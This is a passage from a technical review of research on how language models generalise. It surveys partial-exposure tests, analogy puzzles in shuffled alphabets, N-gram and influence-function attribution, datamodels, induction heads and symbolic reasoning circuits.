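In these studies, researchers had little or no control over what the models had learned. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues avoided this problem in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) by training small transformers from scratch. They used a "partial exposure" test adapted from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021).

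In the test, a red triangle is a "hib", a blue square is a "fep" and a red square is a "hib", and the task is to label a blue triangle. Colour predicts the label in all three examples, and the two squares show that shape does not, so a rule gives "fep", and people usually follow the rule. An exemplar model that weights colour and shape equally gives both labels equal support, because the blue triangle shares its shape with the red triangle, a "hib", and its colour with the blue square, a "fep". The red square shares neither feature with it and so contributes nothing.

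Chan and colleagues replaced the shapes with vectors, so that neither feature had an advantage from the start. They then compared two ways of supplying the examples:

- *Through training.* The transformer learned the labels during training, which stored them in its weights. On the missing combination, it followed the rule completely in all ten training runs.
- *Through the prompt.* The transformer had learned to use labelled examples in its prompt, and the prompt supplied new ones. It now chose the two competing labels about equally often, as an exemplar model would. The prompt also contained a third label, which allowed Chan and colleagues to distinguish this tie from random guessing.

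An attention head that takes a similarity-weighted average of the labels in the prompt would produce such a tie. But the training-context reading is about examples seen in training, and for those examples the transformer did the opposite of what a simple exemplar model predicts.

Defenders of that reading can reply that training also changes the measure of similarity. If only colour counts towards similarity, a sum over the three examples also gives "fep". The experiment therefore refutes only a sum that weights colour and shape equally throughout training. It may also be compatible with the GPT-J study. In Chan and colleagues' data, one feature predicted the label perfectly, whereas no simple feature determines whether an adjective ending in -ous takes -ity. Perhaps networks rely on a single feature when it is enough to predict the answer, and otherwise on finer resemblances.

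Chan and colleagues also gave the coloured-shape problems, in words, to a language model with 70 billion weights. Such a model might be biased towards colour or shape regardless of the examples, so they included a control prompt without the red square, in which colour and shape predict the labels equally well. With this prompt, the model answered by colour more often than by shape. Adding "a red square is hib" makes colour the better predictor, and the model then answered by colour even more often. Adding "a red square is fep" instead makes shape the better predictor, and the model then answered by shape more often than it had with the control prompt. Its answers were therefore partly rule-based, even though all the examples were in the prompt.

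A model with seven billion weights followed the rules less, and one with a billion weights behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model. Larger size alone did not make the small transformers trained on vectors follow rules from the prompt, but they started to do so after training on prompts that required it. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains enough rule-like structure to teach large models to do the same. They did not test how the language models generalise from information in their weights, which would have required retraining them on controlled text.

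### Letter strings in altered alphabets

If the string "abc" changes to "abd", what should "pqr" change to? Most people answer "pqs", because they replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) summarises a 2023 result by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles better than college students. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) notes that GPT-3 also matched or exceeded typical human performance on most of the three researchers' other analogy tasks, including word pairs and grids of digits.

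The ordinary alphabet appears in so many texts that a model could continue "pq" with "r" or "s" from memory. Critics therefore changed the puzzles. In their *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West increased the distance between letters from one to two, so that "abc" might change to "abe". They and other researchers also used shuffled alphabets. For example, a shuffled alphabet might begin "g t m k r b w". If "g t m" changes to "g t k", then "k r b" should change to "k r w", since "w" follows "b" in the new order. Someone relying on the ordinary alphabet would answer "k r c".

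In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and GPT models on analogy puzzles with shuffled alphabets and alphabets made of symbols. They included separate questions to check whether the models understood the basic task. The GPT models solved only about 60% of the puzzles even in the ordinary alphabet, and they did worse when the order was unfamiliar. The models may have done worse because they depended on alphabets they had seen in training, or because they had learned the right relation but had trouble finding their place in a new alphabet.

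Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, defend the second explanation, arguing that the altered puzzles require counting, which language models are known to do poorly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count positions, it solved puzzles in a shuffled alphabet about as well as people. Without code it did significantly worse, in line with the critics' results.

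The experiment shows that GPT-4 could recognise the relation between the strings well enough to write a program for it. Remembering alphabets cannot explain this success, because the shuffled order was new, but GPT-4 might have drawn on programs it remembered, since code that finds an item's position in a list is common in training text.

Difficulty with counting is also a less convincing explanation for failures on the simplest puzzles. If the prompt lists the alphabet, a model can find the letter after "b" without counting, by locating "b" in the list and copying the next item, much as an induction head does. A model that fails at this step may have learned the relation, but it cannot yet apply it reliably to new material.

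Both sides based their arguments on GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), so the results may not hold for models from 2025 and 2026. If counting was the main obstacle, newer models that write out intermediate steps should solve the shuffled puzzles without running code. They should also make more mistakes when a puzzle requires moving further along the alphabet, whether or not the alphabet is shuffled.

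## Which training texts a prediction depends on

If a model's predictions are sums over similar training contexts, removing those contexts should change the predictions. The GPT-J study used word counts from the Pile, but it did not test whether removing particular words from the training text would have changed GPT-J's predictions. Some researchers study this dependence by comparing a model's predictions with what followed similar passages in its training text. Others estimate how the predictions would change if the model had trained on different text, which is called data attribution.

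### Rules made from token counts

The oldest way to predict text from a corpus is to look up the last few tokens of the prompt and count what followed them. These counts are called N-gram statistics. Exact matches become rare as the prompt gets longer, so Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used more flexible rules that keep, drop or generalise each token. For the prompt "made a hot cup of", there are several options:

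- *Keep* every token, and count what followed "made a hot cup of".
- *Drop* "hot", and count what followed "made a cup of".
- *Generalise* "hot", and count what followed "made a", any single token, and "cup of". This includes "made a nice cup of" and "made a small cup of".

Each rule turns its counts into probabilities:

$$R(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{number of times the pattern was followed by } w}{\text{number of times the pattern was followed by any token}}$$

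This is the strict version of the training-context reading, with a kernel that is 1 if a training context matches the pattern and 0 otherwise.

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-4. For every token in 100 new stories, Nguyen compared the model's prediction with those of 378 rules that use up to seven tokens of the prompt, and picked the rule whose prediction was closest. That rule's top prediction matched the model's 78% or 79% of the time, depending on the measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 65% or 68%.

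These figures overstate how well the rules predict the model, because Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's answer. Different rules often give different top tokens, so one of the 378 may match the model's by chance. In Nguyen's extreme example, a set with one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token, would always contain a match. A single rule fixed in advance matched only 57% of the model's top choices on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. That rule uses the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the training text, up to seven tokens. It is crude, and a better one might have matched more.

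But the match is not just luck. Nguyen also compared the full sets of probabilities, using a distance that is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance for the best rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. The fixed rule reached 0.47. So there is often a simple count that resembles the model's prediction, but we don't know how the model would select the right pattern for each prompt. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation.

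The rules fitted best in contexts, even rare ones, where five models trained on the same data in different orders agreed. During training, the model first moved towards rules that use few tokens, then away from them towards rules that use more. Im and colleagues' theorem likewise implies that a model starts out close to simple token statistics.

### Predicting text by explicit matching

Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models*, tested how well a system can predict text by matching alone. Their system, Induction-Gram, builds on Infini-Gram, a search tool that finds the longest ending of a prompt that occurs in a corpus and counts which tokens followed it. Induction-Gram uses these counts if the match is longer than eight or nine tokens. If the prompt itself contains a match at least as long, it uses what followed that match instead.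 If neither match is long enough, it compares the end of the prompt with earlier stretches of the prompt and weights the token that followed each stretch by how similar the stretch is to the end.

The table shows how often each system's top choice was the actual next token in three collections of text. Infini-Gram and Induction-Gram searched a corpus of 383 billion tokens.

| System | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
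|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-Gram | 33.5% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| Induction-Gram | 49.4% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, a language model | 62.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

Explicit matching predicts a surprising share of tokens correctly, but its accuracy is 13 to 19 percentage points below LLaMA2-7B's. Some of that gap may exist because LLaMA2-7B trained on more text, about two trillion tokens. On BabyLM, Infini-Gram was more accurate than LLaMA2-7B when it found a long match, but most prompts had only short matches.

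The result gives limited support to the training-context reading. The similarity-weighted part of Induction-Gram searches only the prompt, not the training text. It also still relies heavily on a neural network, because its similarity measure comes from a small transformer trained to imitate a language model. This measure counts two passages as similar if the language model would predict similar next tokens after them.

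People can also use a search tool like Infini-Gram to find passages in a model's training text that match its answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have seen the passage, but not that the answer depends on it, because the model might have given the same answer without training on it.

### Influence functions

The direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a passage is to remove the passage and retrain the model. This is far too expensive to do for every passage, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result. The influence of a training text $z$ on an output $f$ is

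$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the trained model's weights.
- $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. Training on $z$ pushes the weights in the opposite direction.
- $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average loss over all training texts. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, reduces movement in directions that would quickly raise the loss on other texts.
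- $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the gradient of the output, which might be the log-probability of an answer.

Removing $z$ from $N$ training texts should change the output by about $-I_f(z)/N$. The formula requires only the finished model, while the path kernel depends on the whole course of training.

We can check the formula on the earlier model $y = wx$, which reached $w = 2.4$ after training on the points (1, 2) and (2, 5) and so predicts 7.2 at $x = 3$. The gradient of the prediction is 3, the Hessian is 2.5 and the gradient of the loss on the first point is 0.4. The influence of that point is therefore −3 × 0.4/2.5 = −0.48, and removing it should raise the prediction by 0.24. Retraining on the second point alone gives $w = 2.5$ and a prediction of 7.5, a rise of 0.3. Removing the second point instead should lower the prediction by 0.24, but retraining lowers it by 1.2, to 6. The formula is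 accurate for small changes to the training data, and removing half the data is a large change.

For large models, the Hessian is too big to calculate exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. The original formula also assumes that training has brought the loss to a minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. The modified formula instead estimates what would happen if we nudged the model towards fitting $z$ while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they are now. Grosse and colleagues expect this to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. This limitation is serious here because, on the learned-procedures view, the model uses those circuits to answer.

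In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this partly to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue, a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

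### How influential texts change with model size

Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential texts for a small model typically shared words with the prompt, while those for a large model shared a theme or a type of problem. One prompt was a word problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For a model with 810 million weights, an influential text was a legal document about the clips that secure an elevator. For a model with 52 billion weights, an influential text was a calculation of the average number of friends that four girls have.

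Simple facts were an exception. When the models completed a sentence about how inflation is measured, influential texts for both the small and the large model contained the answer, "the Consumer Price Index". If the estimates are right, a kernel that counts shared words describes small models better than large ones, and predictions of facts better than calculations. A kernel that compares more abstract features could still fit the large model.

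A text had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. With the order reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. The training-context reading predicts this, because on that reading only what followed a similar context contributes to the prediction. But the result is weak evidence for the reading, since training any model to predict the next token favors learning associations in that direction.

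Influence was uneven but spread over many texts. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of the texts examined accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. In a search of ten million texts, that 1% is 100,000 texts. An influence of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a text multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the distribution for eight prompts, and no text had an influence above 1. They conclude that the models learned these answers from many texts together. However, they examined only part of the training data and only the weights in feed-forward layers, so they may have missed more influential texts.

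### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to test whether models reason the way they recall facts. For two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, they estimated how 5 million training documents influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions included "What is the tallest mountain in the world and how tall is it?" The reasoning questions involved short arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations.

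A document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions, even though the numbers differed. Similar correlations appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Ruis and colleagues tested whether similar wording was responsible by adding control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. These mostly showed no correlation either.

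They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Missing data does not fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents outside the top 500 contained answers to steps of the calculation. A search for matching text would have found these documents, although they seem to have had little influence.

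Documents that explained a method ranked much higher. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope. One example was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in $y$ by the difference in $x$.

The view that models learn procedures fits this finding better than the strict version of the training-context reading does, in which a document can only add probability to the tokens it contains. But Ruis and colleagues measured the influence on the whole written solution, not just on the final number. If a solution begins with the slope formula, a document containing that formula could make it more likely even in a simple weighted sum. They also found that some of the correlation seemed to come from how the steps were formatted. It is harder to explain with a weighted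 sum how the model gets from the formula to the right number when documents containing that number have so little influence.

Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual recall, after adjusting for how much information the answer contained. This suggests that reasoning draws on a broader range of documents. For the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence on reasoning than on factual recall. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to remember it, but say the difference could also be noise. They examined only a sample of the training data, so the models might rely on rare documents outside it, though the researchers consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

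*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses training experiments instead of influence estimates. Language models that first trained on abstract, structured data benefited more from later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. A kernel that compares words or topics would give that abstract data almost no weight, so the benefit is easier to explain if the models learned reusable procedures.

### Datamodels and how to score them

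Influence estimates should match what happens when someone actually retrains the model on different data. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's output from which examples its training set includes. In a linear datamodel, each training example $i$ has a score $\tau_i$ for a given prompt, and the effect of removing a set of examples $S$ is simply the sum of their effects:

$$f(\text{all data without } S) \approx f(\text{all data}) - \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i$$

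Researchers evaluate such formulas with the linear datamodeling score, which they calculate as follows:

1. Remove a random set of training examples, such as 1% of the total.
2. Retrain the model and measure its loss on a test prompt.
3. Use the datamodel to predict that loss without retraining.
4. Repeat this for many random sets and compare the ranking of the predicted losses with the ranking of the actual ones.

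The score is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate each $\tau_i$ by working backwards through every step of training to find how a tiny change in the weight of example $i$ would have affected the output. They keep the model's starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so only the choice of examples can change the result. They tested the method on Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. With 1% of the examples removed, the method scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

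*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) appears to have the highest scores published for a language model by October 2026. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 92 million weights on 2,048 passages from TinyStories. The exact calculation scored 0.995 with 1% of the passages removed and 0.996 with 5% removed.

EK-FAC, which Grosse, Ruis and their colleagues relied on, was one of the earlier methods that did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. This is a reason to be cautious about their results, but it does not refute them, because removing random examples tests the combined effect of many small influences, whereas Grosse and Ruis mainly interpreted the top-ranked documents. In a separate test, Ruis and colleagues found that removing top-ranked documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it lowered its accuracy more than removing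 the same number at random.

The near-perfect scores also apply only to fine-tuning. In ordinary training from scratch, a small change in the data can have erratic effects. When this happens, Ilyas and Engstrom note, no method that adds up separate scores for the training examples can work well. One of their solutions is to train the model for a few hundred steps and attribute its outputs only to the data it sees afterwards. The resulting sum leaves out whatever the model learned in those early steps.

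Chen and colleagues also found that different prompts depended on the training passages in many different ways, as we would expect if each prompt had its own set of similar contexts. Since calculating the exact influences takes a lot of computation, they tried to describe the influences on 500 prompts as combinations of 50 shared patterns. This reduced the score to 0.46 even when the patterns were chosen using the exact influences. But some of the differences between prompts may be accidents of one training run, because the starting weights and data order were fixed.

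### Why a linear fit does not show that the model computes a sum

A score of 0.995 measures how the output changes when someone alters the training data, not how the finished model calculates an output from a prompt, so it doesn't prove that the model's predictions are sums over training examples. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance, and removing 1% of the data is usually a small change. Ilyas and Engstrom's scores fell when they removed up to 20% of the data, which they attribute to curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores. For an image classifier that Chen and colleagues tested, the score fell from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5% removed.

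The model $y = wx$, trained on (1, 2) and (2, 5), learns $w = 2.4$ and so predicts 7.2 at $x = 3$. It computes this from the input and $w$ alone, without using either training point again. Yet if we reduce the weight of the first point in training by 1%, the linear formula predicts that the output will rise by 0.0024, which is almost exactly what happens. The formula fails if we remove both points. It estimates that removing the first changes the output by +0.24 and removing the second changes it by −0.24. These effects cancel, so the formula still predicts 7.2, but an untrained model with $w = 0$ outputs 0.

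Effects can also fail to add up because examples are redundant. With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the output at $x = 3$ stays 6 if either point is removed, but falls to 0 if both are. Similarly, if thousands of documents explain how to calculate a slope, each might have almost no influence, even though the model could not have learned the method if it had seen none of them. Such redundancy may partly explain why individual documents have only a weak influence on reasoning.

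Removing passages from a model that did compute a weighted average would not have additive effects either. In the kettle example, removing the passage with weight 0.5 lowers the probability of "tea" from 80% to 60%, and removing the one with weight 0.3 instead lowers it to 71%. These reductions add up to 29 percentage points, but removing both passages lowers the probability by 80 points, because all the remaining weight goes to "coffee". The effects would be exactly additive only if the prediction were a sum of fixed contributions that the model does not rescale, as in the looser version of the claim with a fixed kernel.

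As with Domingos's theorem, the training-context reading would have more support if a kernel fixed in advance predicted the influence scores, and if the scores were concentrated on a few similar contexts. For some facts, the estimated scores tend to be concentrated in this way. For calculations in larger models, they are spread across many documents that share a method with the prompt but rarely contain its answer.

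## How models carry patterns over within a prompt

How a model uses patterns in the prompt is easier to study than how training texts influence it. Researchers can record which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, switch the head off, and see what the model can no longer predict. These experiments show what a trained model compares and whether it adds up words or something more abstract, but they do not directly test whether its predictions are weighted sums over training contexts.

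### A circuit of two heads

An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer. Take the prompt "zor blick mun zor", and assume that each invented word is one token. The pattern suggests "blick" as the next token, and the two heads arrive at it as follows:

1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the vector at the next position. The vector at "blick" now records that "zor" came before it.
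2. The induction head computes a query from the last token, "zor", and compares it with keys that depend on the recorded previous tokens. The key at "blick" matches.
3. The induction head gives most of its weight to "blick", and its output raises the logit of "blick".

If a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, the weights are:

| Token | Recorded previous token | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
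| zor | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| blick | zor | 4 | 0.948 |
| mun | blick | 0 | 0.017 |
| zor | mun | 0 | 0.017 |

With the prompt "zor blick mun zor tave zor", two positions match, and "blick" and "tave" each get a weight of about 0.48. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $t_n$ is the last token, the head's total weight on a token $w$ is

$$\sum_i \frac{K(t_{i-1}, t_n)}{\sum_j K(t_{j-1}, t_n)}\,[t_i = w]$$

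This is the strict version of the training-context formula, with stretches of the prompt in place of training contexts. An induction head therefore predicts by taking a similarity-weighted average over contexts.

The same example is a problem for the training-context reading. Training texts contain many repeated sequences, but a different token completes each one. Adding up those continuations would spread the probability over thousands of tokens and not single out "blick", so the model must have learned to copy.

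The match doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the prompt is "doctor Okafor nurse Lind physician", and "physician" scores 3 against "doctor", 1 against "nurse" and 0 against everything else. The head then gives "Okafor" a weight of 0.78 and "Lind" 0.11. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compare this softer form to a nearest-neighbour search. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copy random sequences exactly but also match more loosely:

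- One head helps to translate. When the prompt contains a sentence in English and then in French, the head attends to the English word whose translation comes next, and on the whole its output favours the right French word.
- Another head matches types of phrase. In a list of two-word phrases, each followed by a number for its type, "January bird" has the same type as "April fish" but shares a word with "grey bird". The head attended mainly to "April fish". On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places.

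The translation head does more than the formula describes, because it promotes a counterpart of the earlier word instead of the word itself. The relational reading requires this kind of substitution, though here the model may need only a learned link between words with the same meaning. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such heads exist but not how much large models rely on them.

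### Training curves and ablations

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including the softer kind, account for most in-context learning in large models. They studied 34 transformers during training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-head circuit, never showed the rise.

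The timing could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let a key combine information from the current and previous tokens, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then did improve, and deeper models improved earlier than before. The most direct evidence came from small attention-only models, where switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, and describe their evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

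Later work has weakened the broader claim. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its errors on tokens it could have predicted by copying a repeated sequence. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. The model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained one at repeating random sequences, and only one of its 128 heads matched repeated tokens strongly, compared with 12 in the normal model.

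It still learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, and did so at about the same point in training. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, this model did better than the normal model on 26 of 28 tasks. A stricter version, which ignored 52.5% of the tokens, still did better than the normal model on 16 of 26.

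The measure Olsson and colleagues used got worse in these models during training, so it seems to reflect mostly exact copying. The experiment did not remove copying completely and covered only one size of model, but it is good evidence that a model can learn a task from examples without first developing strong induction heads. *Beyond Induction Heads*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), similarly found that when a model has to infer a task from examples, its training goes through several phases with a different circuit in each.

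### Counting within the prompt

An induction head matches one token. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for heads that match longer stretches. The team generated artificial languages from small hidden Markov processes, like those Shai and colleagues used. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the model had to predict the next symbol. The test languages were new to the model, so it could learn each one only from the prompt.

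In an eight-layer transformer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous symbol. Together they can record the last two symbols at each position. A head in layer 5 then attended to the symbols that had followed the same pair earlier. If the prompt ends in "nh", and "nh" was followed by "a" three times and by "c" once, such a head gives "a" three times as much weight as "c". This is a 3-gram count, which covers three symbols including the predicted one.

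To find out what larger transformers compute, Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of a 12-layer model with those of several simpler methods. Their measure is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one prediction into the other:

| Compared with | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| A small network that combines counts | 0.16 |
| A 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| The Baum-Welch learner | 0.31 |
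| The true language | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions are closer to those based on counts of what followed similar contexts than to those of the Baum-Welch learner, which uses a standard method to infer the hidden process from the strings. The closest match to the transformer is a small neural network that is given how often each symbol occurs overall, after the last symbol, and after the last two. It learns how to combine these frequencies, and the combination need not be a weighted average. Counts from the prompt therefore explain much of the transformer's prediction, but a single fixed average over matching contexts explains less.

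The comparison is weaker evidence against the Bayesian view than it may seem. An ideal Bayesian would weigh every language that could have produced the prompt, and no one knows an efficient general way to calculate that prediction. The Baum-Welch learner is only a substitute, since it fits a process to each prompt separately and cannot use what the transformer learned from other languages. The distances also cover only the first 100 symbols, where even an ideal predictor would often be unsure which language it was seeing. The transformer's internal vectors also showed more clearly than those of other architectures whether two positions came from the same hidden state, so the transformer may represent something about hidden causes as well as counts.

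Such counts also help with ordinary text. Akyürek and colleagues gave language models with 340 million weights heads that match longer stretches of text, and perplexity fell by up to 6.7%.

### Heads that improve during the prompt

Longer matches matter because the same token often has several continuations. In a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a basic induction head gives "Antonio" and "Francisco" equal weight after "San". Saanum, Demircan and colleagues found induction heads that learn from the prompt which earlier cases to use, so their attention becomes more accurate as the prompt gets longer (*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, 2025).

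They tested this with sequences built from chunks. For example, one chunk might be "b c a" and another "c b a", so "c" is followed by "a" in the first and by "b" in the second. A harder version grouped these chunks into larger ones. All three Qwen2.5 models in the main experiments, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the continuation from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to all continuations alike. Switching off every induction head reduced the two smaller models' predictions to chance level and made the largest model's predictions much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

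The later heads rely on what Saanum and colleagues call context-matching heads, whose outputs indicate whether the current chunk is the same as the one before it. When the researchers switched off one such head in the model with 1.5 billion weights, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely stopped favoring those in the right chunk. The circuit therefore has separable parts, one that finds possible continuations and one that determines which of them are relevant. The researchers found the same pattern in a smaller set of experiments on four more models from other families or generations.

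The word "learn" may overstate what these heads do. Some improvement is inevitable, because a head cannot attend to an earlier copy of a chunk until there is one. The context-matching head that the researchers switched off attends to the previous token. A chain of such heads could pass along a longer stretch of recent text, which would make the later heads similar to those Akyürek and colleagues found.

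The last step is still a weighted average over earlier continuations, but earlier layers now compute similarity from the surrounding text instead of making a fixed comparison of two words. Saanum and colleagues also tested 32 short English prompts, including one about San Antonio and San Francisco, and the later heads generally preferred the right continuation. Some prompts required knowledge from training, such as the fact that Stephen King writes fiction, so context-matching heads alone cannot explain the results. The researchers say it is unclear whether the circuit could handle puzzles that depend on abstract relations.

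### The grid-tracing dispute

For one task, researchers disagree about whether such matching is enough. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited by a random walk, in which every step goes to a neighbouring square. The prompt did not include the grid. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours.

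As the walk went on, the model got better at predicting valid steps. Park and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted them along the two directions in which these averages varied most. With enough text, the plot looked like the grid. Words from neighbouring squares came closest together shortly before accuracy rose sharply. Park and colleagues conclude that the model reorganises its representations to match the structure of the prompt, and that this lets it do the task. Accuracy did not follow the curve they expected from simple copying, in which the model would answer perfectly once it had seen the current word once or twice.

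In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be one of its neighbours, so an induction head that copies it makes a valid prediction. To test this, he switched off different groups of the model's 1,024 heads on a four-by-four grid:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
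|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

The task depends on both parts of the induction circuit. But even with the top 32 induction heads off, the model scored twice as high as a model that gave the 16 words equal probability, which would score about 0.20. Its accuracy also kept rising with more text. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 might explain this, or the model might have another way to do the task.

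The plots suggest that the grid pattern does not cause the good predictions. When Arditi switched off the top induction heads, accuracy fell by more than half but the grid remained visible. The grid broke up when Arditi switched off the previous-token heads. These heads mix each word's vector with the vector of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Arditi imitated this mixing by taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. Doing this once was enough to produce a grid in the plot.

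This mixing would probably also explain an odd result from Park and colleagues. They arranged the days of the week in a scrambled circle, and the model learned to follow it. But the usual order of the week still dominated the vectors, and the scrambled circle appeared only in weaker directions. Adding some of a neighbour's vector to each day would leave most of the original arrangement in place.

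Arditi acknowledges that his imitation simplifies what heads do to the vectors they copy and does not explain why the grid appears only after a long stretch of text. Park and colleagues also report a preliminary experiment in which altering the vectors along the plotted directions affected accuracy. This could be because the model uses the grid pattern, or because those directions also carry information about which word is which, which an induction head needs.

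*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models can use the pattern for something else. The models did form such patterns, but they had difficulty using them when instructions came between the walk and the question. On balance, copying better explains the predictions in grid tracing. If so, these predictions come mostly from a weighted average over earlier continuations, even though the plots suggest a more abstract process.

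### Variables in place of words

Copying the word that came next cannot solve the following puzzle, which has invented words and one example per line:

- wug dax wug
- fep lim fep
- zor blick …

The answer is "zor", because the third word repeats the first. Researchers call this an ABA rule. Under an ABB rule, as in "wug dax dax", the answer would be "blick". An average over the words that completed the earlier lines would give "wug" and "fep", both wrong. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B puzzles of this kind with random English tokens, and it answered 95% correctly. They propose that three types of attention head work in sequence:

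1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the first two. For "wug dax wug", their output records that the third word repeats the first. This is the variable A, and it is largely the same for "fep lim fep".
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the third word of each example and collect the variables found there. Both are A, so they predict A.
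3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word that has the role A in the unfinished line and copy it, which gives "zor".

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from one prompt into another. In a simplified version with one example per prompt, the first prompt is "wug dax wug, zor blick" and the second is "dax wug wug, blick zor". In both, the example ends in "wug" and the correct answer is "zor", but the first follows ABA and the second ABB. If the heads carried only words, copying their outputs from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer at "zor". If they carry variables, the first prompt should now follow ABB, which gives "blick". The logits shifted towards "blick", which can't simply have been copied over as an answer because it isn't the answer to either original prompt.

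Yang and colleagues also switched off the heads with the largest effects, one after another. For each of the three types of head, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to almost zero. When they instead switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to lower the probability as much. The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads, as the scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.13.

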